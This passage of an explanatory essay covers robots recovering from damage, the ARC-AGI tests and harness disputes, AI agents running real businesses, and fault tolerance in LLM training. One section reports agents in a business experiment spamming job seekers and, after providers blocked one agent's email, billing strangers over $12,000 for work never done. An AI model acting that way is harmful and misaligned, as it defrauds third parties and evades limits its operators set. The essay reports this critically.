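With two legs missing, the robot still walked at about half its best undamaged speed. For the four unrepaired injuries, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. Most runs matched the claim in the paper's summary of recovery in less than two minutes, but one in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. In two of the 240 runs, the robot reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule and used the best gait it had found.

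The second robot was an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The researchers gave it 14 faults, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees, a joint that was always 45 degrees out, or both at once, and tested each fault 15 times. With 12 of the faults, the arm got within 5 cm of the bin's centre in every run, usually in under half a minute. With the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs. According to Loria's press material, the arm "always figured out a way to perform its task", which is true only in the sense that it succeeded at least once with every fault.

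The two difficult faults show a limit of the method. The arm's map stored one posture for each gripper position, favouring postures in which the joints bent evenly. The postures that would have worked after those faults were too different from these to be in the map. According to Loria's material, a robot can adapt to any damage as long as some way of doing the job remains. The arm's results contradict this, because a solution must also be in the map or close to something that is.

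The map was still essential. In simulations of robots with one leg missing, Cully and colleagues tried the same kind of statistical search on the 36 numbers without a map, and it did not find gaits that worked. Ashby's homeostat had also tried one setting after another, but it did not use its failures to choose the next one.

The robot did most of the work of noticing the fault, deciding what to do and doing it. Its camera measured its speed, and its software selected and ran every trial. A person still had to specify how large a drop in speed should start the process, and sometimes people started it themselves. For example, when the university waxed the laboratory floor, the robot's usual gait stopped working. The researchers launched the algorithm, and a few minutes later the robot could walk on wax. Nobody had prepared it for wax or for missing legs, so it had some adaptability, though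 only in how it walked.

### A controller that remembers its falls

The six-legged robot needed a map made for its particular body, and it had to stop work and run experiments to recover from damage. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), of the robotics company Skild AI, tried to remove both requirements. They trained a single policy that could control many kinds of legged and wheeled robot and adjust to a new or damaged body while the robot moved.

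Their training program generated about 100,000 simulated robots, none copied from a commercial model. The robots had two or four legs, some with wheels, and their joints, weight, balance and motors varied far more than usual. The policy received no description of the body it was controlling, so it could do well only by inferring the body's characteristics from the results of its commands. For example, a motor that moves less than expected may be weak or carrying a heavy load.

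Making such inferences takes memory. An ordinary policy, π(a | s), chooses an action from the current situation, and most walking robots add only a few tenths of a second of history. LocoFormer's policy has the form

π(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁),

so each action can depend on what the robot has sensed and done before. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models. It divides the past into segments of 128 time steps, and each of its layers can draw on one segment further back than the layer below. With six layers this gives a reach of up to 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

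The memory also continues after a fall. In training, a simulated robot could make several attempts, and the program rewarded their total result rather than each one separately. A fall lowered the total, but the policy could make up the loss by using the fall to do better on the next attempt. Training therefore favoured policies that made use of their failures. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the damaged robot adapts entirely through in-context learning, without being retrained.

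Liu and colleagues measured how well this worked on simulated versions of ten real robots that were not in the training set. Each faced 1,000 environments with rough ground and had to travel towards a random goal. A score of 1 meant full progress. These were the averages:

| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
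| Policy given a description of the body, with short memory | 0.78 |
| Older type of memory network, with the same training | 0.37 |
| Expert policy trained on that robot | 0.99 |

The policy with the short memory could use only 64 steps, a little over a second, but it was given a description of the body's layout in advance. LocoFormer's higher score suggests that several seconds of experience can be more useful than such a description. The largest difference was on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, where the policy with the description scored 0.07 and LocoFormer scored 0.87, rising to 0.96 with practice. The older network's very low score is harder to interpret, because Liu and colleagues chose and trained all the competitors themselves, and a design can fail through poor tuning.

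They also examined the network's internal activity while it controlled four humanoid robots. The activity was similar for all four at first, but separated into distinct clusters within five seconds. The network evidently stored something about which body it was controlling. This is much less than the 2006 self-model, which a person could inspect and the robot could use to plan a gait.

None of these ten robots was damaged, so the scores measure performance in unfamiliar bodies, not damaged ones. The evidence about damage comes from demonstrations on physical robots, which Skild AI's researchers describe and show in videos without giving success rates. In one, they locked a knee of a four-legged robot as it walked. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs, and was walking again after two or three seconds. Another robot began to step instead of roll when they locked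 its wheels, and went back to rolling when they unlocked them. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

In the most drastic demonstration, the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs. At first it only stepped on the spot, but then it began to travel by swinging its thighs widely. The paper gives the time this took as seven or eight seconds in its text and tens of seconds in a picture caption. The locked knee and wheels were milder faults, which the researchers produced by overriding the software, leaving the parts intact.

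Skild AI's demonstrations show that such recoveries are possible, but not how often they happen. Cully and colleagues reported slower recoveries, but over 240 counted runs, which is much better evidence of reliability. Skild AI's robots adapted to changes that the designers had not included in training, such as walking on three legs, so the demonstrations are evidence of adaptability as well as resilience. However, the training covered thousands of varied bodies, so it is difficult to say how different a three-legged robot is from those bodies.

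Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot, although it takes less computing per robot if many different robots use the policy. They also acknowledge that they had to design the space of simulated bodies by hand, which might be hard for skills other than walking. The robot also keeps no lasting record of the damage, so if someone erased its memory, it would have to work out again how to walk with it.

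### Robots made of robots

A robot can also survive damage because of how its body is built. Yu, Matthews and colleagues built walking robots from identical modules (*Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026). Each module is about half a metre long and looks like two sticks joined by a ball. The ball contains a motor, battery and computer, so a single module can roll, turn and jump (Northwestern University, *These robots are born to run — and never die*).

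A module has 18 places where another can attach, which allows 435 different robots of two modules and roughly 100 billion of five. The researchers looked for good designs with a computer search that proposed a body, trained a walking policy for it in simulation, and used the result to choose the next body. They then built designs with three, four and five modules, which ran over sand, mud, gravel and tree roots. When a robot detected that it had fallen over, it switched to a second policy that turned it upright.

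To study damage, however, Yu and colleagues used a fairly ordinary body of their own design, with one module as the torso and four as legs. In simulation, they trained separate expert policies for the intact robot, for robots missing one leg or both hind legs, and for a single remaining module. They then trained a transformer to imitate these experts, so that one policy could control whatever remained of the robot.

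Most of the damage tests were also in simulation. The program cut legs at places that had not occurred in training, sampled ten sets of cuts for each pattern of lost legs, and ran each set five times. In most cases, the robots travelled further under the new policy than under the original walking policy. They did so almost every time when they had lost two diagonally opposite legs or three legs, or when one or two modules were still attached but had no power. Training had included none of these kinds of damage. But outperforming the original policy is a low standard, because that policy had never encountered damage, and some of the damaged robots covered little ground under either.

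There is less evidence from physical robots, with only three amputation tests. These show that the policy can work outside a simulation, but they are too few to estimate a success rate. Much of the recovery also reflects resilience that the researchers built in by training the policy for amputation. The results for patterns missing from training are better evidence of adaptability.

Each module has its own battery and computer, and this redundancy means that losing one leg does not cut off power to the others. In the experiments, though, a separate computer controlled all the modules. It received their sensor readings over WiFi, worked out the movements and sent back commands 20 times a second. Yu and colleagues did this for convenience and say that each module could do the computing on its own. But in the setup they tested, a fault in that one computer or its network could have disabled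 every module at once, a common-cause failure that extra legs cannot prevent.

The paper states that the robots can neither repair nor rearrange themselves, so people have to do both. A loose module can roll, but it cannot reattach itself because the modules are bolted together. The university's press release therefore goes beyond the experiments when it says that a lost leg can "roll home and rejoin its team".

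### Limping is not healing

Loria's press material makes the same distinction, stating that the six-legged robot "does not 'repair' itself" but behaves like someone with a painful knee who finds a way to limp. At best, a robot could keep going until it reached a workshop. The test with the makeshift repair shows why adaptation is useful even after a repair. A leg with a patched tip differs slightly from the one the standard gait was designed for, and with that gait the robot walked at only half its usual speed. It took a median of 29 seconds to find a gait that was nearly as fast as before the damage.

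Some materials can mend themselves to a limited extent. *Self-healing soft pneumatic robots* (2017), by Seppe Terryn and colleagues, describes a soft gripper, a soft hand and artificial muscles made from a rubbery polymer. Some of the polymer's chemical bonds break when it is warm and re-form as it cools. Air pressure moves these parts, so even a small puncture can disable them. The researchers cut and punctured the parts, then gently heated them. The damage closed without leaving a weak spot, and the parts regained almost all of their performance.

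This repair made the original part work again, which none of the walking robots achieved. But people noticed the damage and supplied the heat, whereas human skin starts healing on its own. The polymer could also only close a wound, not grow back a missing piece, and a motor or battery made of ordinary materials would still need replacing.

A robot that could replace its own motors would need to find the right part, undo fastenings and handle objects it had not seen before. Moravec's paradox is most obvious in this sort of work, and robots have improved at it. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a policy called π0.5 on two-armed wheeled robots in homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, with some failures. The company had trained the policy partly on recordings of robots in about 100 other homes. By the company's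 own measurements, the policy did almost as well in a new home as one also trained on data from that home.

Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen takes more general capability than dropping a ball into a bin, but the robots in those homes had two working arms. Cully's robot arm coped with broken joints, but it had the bin's exact position. A household robot with a jammed elbow would have to work out what it could still reach while also working out how to grip an unfamiliar cup. It would need considerably finer control to replace its own elbow motor.

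## 2019 to 2026: tests of learning in unfamiliar tasks

Robots that find a new gait after losing a leg have adapted only in how they walk. Testing whether a machine can adapt more widely requires tasks that nobody prepared it for and a way to measure how quickly it learns them. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed such a measure in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The tests he and his colleagues based on it are now the best-known evidence about adaptability in language models.

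### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence because people can supply a machine with it. Programmers can write in the solution, as they did for Fairy-Stockfish, or give a learning system as much practice as it needs. OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games against itself. Even so, it could use fewer than 20 of the game's more than 100 characters.

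He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over many tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

*Priors* are the information the system has about the task before practice, and *experience* is what it learns about the task from practice. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond what the practice covered. Chollet defined all three using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would solve the task. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly in every case, so his formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring machines.

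Suppose two programs reach the same standard at Horde. In made-up units, the generalisation difficulty is 10 and each program has priors of 5. A program that needed 5 units of experience scores 10/(5 + 5) = 1, while one that needed 995 scores 10/(5 + 995) = 0.01. If the slow program keeps practising until it has seen almost every position in the test, the generalisation difficulty also drops towards zero, and so does the program's score, even though it may have become very skilled.

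The formula is hard to apply to language models because it is difficult to tell how much of a seemingly new puzzle their training text already covered.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which one hidden rule turns the left grid into the right one. The rule might be to fill in every area that a line encloses. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and they give only a few examples, so Chollet had some control over priors and experience.

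In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet recalled that language models' scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so the format was familiar, but Chollet still thought o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model could.

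*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that all the puzzles share one narrow structure. Each has a single correct answer, and the test-taker always looks for the simplest rule that fits. A machine could excel at this and still do badly on problems with several reasonable answers. Chollet himself had said that ARC-AGI-1 was not an "acid test" for general intelligence.

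ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with harder puzzles that combined several rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and an annual competition. It reported that the best entry of 2025 scored 24% and cost $0.20 per puzzle. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

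Many successful entries in 2025 used what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a *refinement loop*. The system proposes a solution, often as a short program, tests it on the example grids and uses the errors to revise it. But *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that the best commercial models could reason well only where their training had given them enough knowledge. This makes contamination harder to detect, since a model may have trained on so much similar material that even a secret puzzle is familiar.

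### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced them, explains that players get no description of the rules or the aim. They have a few actions and have to find out what each one does, what counts as winning and how to win. In one game, one action rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to realise that the aim is to reproduce a picture in the corner of the screen.

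Human players of ARC-AGI-3, like the AI systems, get no instructions. This removes the main unfairness in the Horde comparison, where a human would have been told the new rule and the chess network could not be. Human players solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

Solving a game is not enough for full marks, because the score also depends on how many actions the machine takes. ARC Prize had ten people play each game for the first time and, as The Decoder describes the launch rules, used the second-best of them as the baseline. The score for a completed level is

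score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)², up to a maximum of 100%.

Suppose the human needed 10 actions for a level. A machine that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio of human to machine actions is squared, trying everything until something works earns a very low score. Scores are capped at 100%, even for a machine that takes only 5 actions, so being very quick on one level cannot make up for doing badly on another.

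Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. For example, if three levels had weights of 1, 2 and 3 (not ARC Prize's actual weights), a machine that scored 25% on the first, 100% on the second and 0% on the third would score (0.25 + 2 + 0)/6, or 37.5%, overall.

A machine could therefore score 62.7% by solving every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline player, or by solving some levels efficiently and failing the rest, so the score isn't the share of levels solved. People can also solve every game and score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

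The rule counts only actions in the game, so it doesn't limit how long a machine can compute between them. It also doesn't count the practice a model had before the test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a player needs within one game, which is only part of experience as Chollet's formula defines it.

### From half a per cent to 62.7%

The best models could hardly play these games at first. ARC Prize's revised figures put the highest score at launch at 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) interpreted the large gap on an early version of the test as a sign that machines lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. That was a reasonable description of machines at the time, but it was out of date within months.

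ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games by two models of spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, to find out why they failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth step in the painting game how to rotate the container and how to pour, but never combined the two to copy the picture. The models also mistook new games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout and wasted its actions looking for a ball and paddle that weren't there. It knew Breakout but applied that knowledge to the wrong game, unlike the networks that failed at altered versions of Breakout because they had learned too little about how the game worked.

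ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game and had AI programs compare the models' reasoning with it, so the findings call for some caution. What a model writes while it reasons may also not fully explain why it acts as it does.

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores and the 0.50% from March come closest to a like-for-like series, because ARC Prize tested the models with the same basic setup instead of letting each company choose its own.

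Astra played very differently from the spring models. It summarised each game as a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track events. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is consistent with its score of 62.7%, because the score compares it with the second-best of ten players, which is a harder standard than the median.

The scores apparently continued to rise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of ARC Prize's results of 4 December, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. These two figures are less certain than the earlier ones because ARC Prize's own table gives no Standard scores for these models, although it agrees with Faisal's separate figures for company-specific harnesses.

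### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same test on the same day. The model's weights were identical in both runs, but the harnesses differed in what they let it remember from one action to the next.

OpenAI had raised this problem in July, puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act, and ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

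OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning available for later actions, and *compaction* summarizes a record that gets too long instead of cutting off its beginning. The model also produced about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn.

OpenAI's figures cannot support the comparison in the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5 had scored 30.16% on games that ARC Prize does not publish, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ones. The public games seem to have been easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the unpublished ones with ARC Prize's harness.

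ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and its Provider Adapter harness adds retained reasoning and compaction. These were the results at four settings for how much the model reasons, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
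|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning improved the score a great deal with the Standard harness, presumably because the model had to reconstruct its understanding from its notes, but made almost no difference with the adapter. More reasoning also lowered the overall cost, since the model finished the games in fewer actions.

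### Whose memory it is

ARC Prize used a plain harness because it wanted to test the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who build special software around it. An experiment with Duke University, described in The Decoder's report on the launch, showed that such software can make people's adaptation to a game look like the model's. With a harness that people had written for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

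Retained reasoning differs from a harness made for the test because it contains no information about any game. OpenAI used the same settings in its ordinary products and trained its models to work with them. Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the test or contained knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if they were available to every user and testers reported them and their cost. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue".

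Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers objected to Astra's top score because it depended on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use, which makes the score hard to compare with those of other models. The testers also cannot see the reasoning that the adapter carries forward, so they cannot check exactly what the model remembered. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that the harness caused its low scores, although ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found that the harness had a large effect too.

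When judging whether a machine can adapt, though, memory should count as part of the machine. A human player who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do much worse. OpenAI had built Astra's memory in advance, but not for these games, and nobody noticed Astra's mistakes for it, chose its next move or told it what a game was about. The Standard harness also stores notes, so 62.7% is not the score of the model alone either.

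The 99.9% score is therefore the better measure of what OpenAI's complete system could do, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing different companies' models. Mixing the two kinds of score exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's results table lists Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September without identifying the harness used for each, and much of the apparent jump comes from the change of harness.

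### Whether the games were unfamiliar

Secret games prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train it on thousands of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence of this from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less on Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and its score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of two other models. It stated the hidden rules before making a move when a puzzle used common mechanics, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a puzzle combined rules in a less familiar way.

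Ning thought this pattern was consistent with the model having been trained on that kind of game, but his test could not show what Anthropic had trained it on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Both may be right, since practice on many games can teach a model the usual tricks and also how to explore and test its guesses.

Human testers had practice as well. They had never seen these particular games, but most had presumably played others and had spent their lives finding out what unfamiliar objects do, so it would be unfair to require a machine to start with no experience. The important measure is how much the new task differs from earlier ones, and nobody can measure that well for a model whose training data are secret.

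The competition entries are easier to interpret because their makers have to publish them. ARC Prize awarded its first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3 to "The Duck", an entry by Tufa Labs. It uses a small open-source language model that writes and runs Python programs to investigate each game. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the year's competition with 72.56%. People had designed its system for this kind of game, so it is poor evidence of wide adaptability. But they could not have designed it for the hidden games, which the system had to work out alone.

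Together, these results are strong evidence that machines can do more than repeat what someone prepared them for. By the end of 2026, several systems could learn the rules and aim of a small unexplained game in about as few actions as a person. The results do not establish how much of this ability carries over to other kinds of task.

### Fifteen businesses that lost money

ARC Prize itself points out that the games are closed and deterministic. In a *deterministic* game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single try can show what a button does. By contrast, a shopkeeper who lowers a price and sells more that day cannot be sure the price was the reason. A closed game also has a definite aim and a point at which the player has won. Nothing outside the game matters, so the player never has to decide whether to stop for something more important.

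In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents choose their own business ideas and compete to make the largest profit from real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Andon Labs let each of three models start five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, email, web hosting and a browser, and could create other agents to help them. They were not allowed to approach strangers or sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

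The businesses included one called Santa Picked Up and another called Same Day Funeral Programs. After 77 hours all 15 had lost money. Andon Labs lists sales and losses for each, which give the following totals and averages:

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

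Astra came first because it spent the least, including only about $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have ranked higher, because it would have lost no money. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model was best at business. Fable 5.2 lost more than Astra but was the only model to find more than one customer.

Andon Labs' test shows that a model with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which GPT-6.2 had with the adapter, can still fail to sell anything. It does not show that the agents lacked an ability that people have. Few people could start a business from nothing and make a profit in just over three days without contacting potential customers, and the published results include no human competitors. The sample was also small, at five businesses per model.

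An earlier experiment better shows how agents behave when a plan stops working. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200, mostly in fees for running the models. The agent based on Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Another was inactive for more than 40 consecutive hours.

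The agent based on Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It responded by sending strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled. This was adaptable in a narrow sense, since the agent lost one way of reaching people and quickly found another. But although it kept to its goal, it lacked the related skill of recognising when not to pursue it. A person in its place would normally know, without being told, not to bill strangers for nothing.

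Agents have done better at work with clearer aims. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. In one breakdown by type of work, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. The company's estimates suggest that the agents' ability varies a great deal between tasks that a human specialist might regard as closely related.

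### Whether general intelligence has arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day decide that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) had been created at about that time, and perhaps with that model.

The evidence for his claim goes beyond one set of games. The same model could write software, solve hard mathematical problems and design objects for engineers. It could also learn unexplained games efficiently, which disproves any claim made before 2026 that a general-purpose model never could. Deep Blue lacked this combination of breadth and adaptability.

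ARC Prize nevertheless refused to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system had this ability. It called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization", though within a tightly limited format.

Other measurements support its caution. Live Science reports that Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on an overall index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and did worse at some tasks, including customer service. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that OpenAI had rerun tests with slightly different setups to get the best scores. Rerunning tests might explain small changes in published scores, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on a harness that OpenAI didn't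 choose. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, considered the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly continued to use a different model.

ARC Prize has produced a harder test each time machines have mastered the last. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require players to invent new ideas. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper openly describes the remaining gap between AI and people as a moving target. Making the tests harder is consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI, even if it might look like moving the goalposts, because a machine does not meet that definition if people can easily learn some skill that it cannot. But no finite series of tests can establish that a machine can learn *any* human skill, so ARC Prize can show that a machine falls short of AGI but cannot prove that one has reached it.

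Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks general intelligence is the wrong target. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper he co-wrote, argues that people are not really general. They are good at the things their ancestors needed and poor at many others, and they overestimate their range because they rarely notice what they cannot do. LeCun and his co-authors would rather have machines that specialise, and judge them by how quickly they learn important new tasks, including tasks that no human does well.

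Both sides value fast learning, as Chollet did in 2019, but they disagree about which tasks should count. LeCun and his co-authors could regard a system as a great success if it could learn to predict the behaviour of any new material in an hour, even if it could never learn to run a shop. By ARC Prize's definition, that system would not be AGI, because people can learn to run shops.

LeCun's target may well be better for engineers, who seldom need a machine to have exactly the same abilities as a person. But it doesn't address whether machines can adapt as people do. A chess program that mastered the Horde variant in a minute would be impressively adaptable, but it would still have to learn everyday things that people know, such as what a fire alarm means.

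## 2024 to 2026: keeping AI hardware running through faults and power cuts

GPT-6 Astra could learn a game without instructions about as efficiently as a person, but a power cut at its data centre would have stopped it in the middle of a move. Every AI program needs working chips, cooling and electricity, however capable it is. Better play would not have saved Deep Thought from forfeiting a chess game when its power failed.

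According to the pulled-plug argument, this dependence makes machines fragile in a way that people are not. A single fault or pulled plug can stop an AI system from doing anything, while a person keeps going through small injuries and can live for weeks without food. The dependence is real, but it doesn't by itself separate machines from people, who can't think for long without a heartbeat and oxygen. The argument also works only if the machine's fragility is unavoidable. Engineers reply that they can store a program's work where a power cut won't erase it, keep spare parts ready, and spread a system over several buildings.

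Training a large language model is a hard test of that reply because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks or months. Several companies have published records of how often something broke.

### Saving the work

While a model trains, its weights are held in the chips' working memory, which loses its contents without power. *Checkpointing* means saving the state of the training to lasting storage at regular intervals. This includes the weights, the running averages used to calculate how far to adjust each weight, and a record of which training data has already been used. After a failure, the software loads the latest copy and repeats the work done since it was saved.

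Meta relied on checkpoints when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. Its report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), records 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, mostly for maintenance or changes to the training, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Because the GPUs worked in step, a single failure could force all of them to restart.

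The individual chips were fairly reliable, with one unexpected interruption per GPU in nearly six years on average. Across 16,000 GPUs, that meant one every 186 minutes, or almost eight a day. Von Neumann had described the same problem in 1948 for computers built from telephone relays.

Meta nevertheless spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Most of these recoveries count as the machine's own if we judge by who or what noticed the fault, chose a response and carried it out, although engineers had written the recovery software.

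### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on copying, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after each failure. Let C be the time it takes to save, T the interval between saves, and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work. This happens once in every M, so repeated work takes up a fraction T/(2M). The total loss is

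L = C/T + T/(2M).

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains. Setting C/T = T/(2M) gives

T = √(2CM), and the loss is then L = √(2C/M).

The formula for T dates from a 1974 paper by Young. For Llama 3, M was 186 minutes. If saving took one minute (an assumed figure), the best interval would be √372, or about 19 minutes, and the loss about 10%. With ten times as many failures, M would be 18.6 minutes and the loss would rise to about 33%, even with saves every six minutes. These are the results for two saving times:

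| Time to save | Mean time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 186 minutes | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 1 minute | 18.6 minutes | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 1 second | 186 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |
| 1 second | 18.6 minutes | 47 seconds | 4.2% |

Faster saving is therefore very effective, but the table leaves out restart time. A ten-minute restart would add about 5 percentage points to the loss at Llama 3's failure rate and about 54 at ten times that rate. No choice of saving interval can fix this. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of the formula that includes restarts. For the first row of the table, a ten-minute restart lengthens the best interval only from 19 minutes to about 21. To lose less time, engineers had to make restarts faster or avoid restarting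 every chip.

### Training through a failure

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by TikTok's parent company. The system saves a checkpoint after every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. It keeps backups on other machines in the cluster so that it doesn't have to fetch them from distant storage, and it chooses those machines so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both the original and the backup. Spare machines, already running and tested, can replace failed ones at once. When the system can't tell which machine is faulty, it removes a whole group of suspects and continues training, because a long search would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

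The system can also return to an earlier version of the training program by itself, because engineers keep changing the program during a run that lasts months and may introduce bugs. With these methods, one job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of three months on productive training. That job was smaller than Meta's, so the result does not show that they would be enough for a much larger job.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, its own AI chips, in more than one data centre. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour. Previously, the whole system might have waited ten minutes or more for healthy replacements. For Gemini 2.5, the software disconnected the affected block of chips and continued with the rest after a delay of tens of seconds. Training ran at about 97% of its normal speed while the block recovered. In most cases, this graceful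 degradation needed no staff.

The TPUs spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went on these rearrangements, and the other half on rare cases where they failed. About 4.5% of the computed steps repeated or undid earlier work while engineers investigated problems with the model, so about 89% of the run went toward new progress. Companies' published percentages are not fully comparable, since each company decides what to count as useful.

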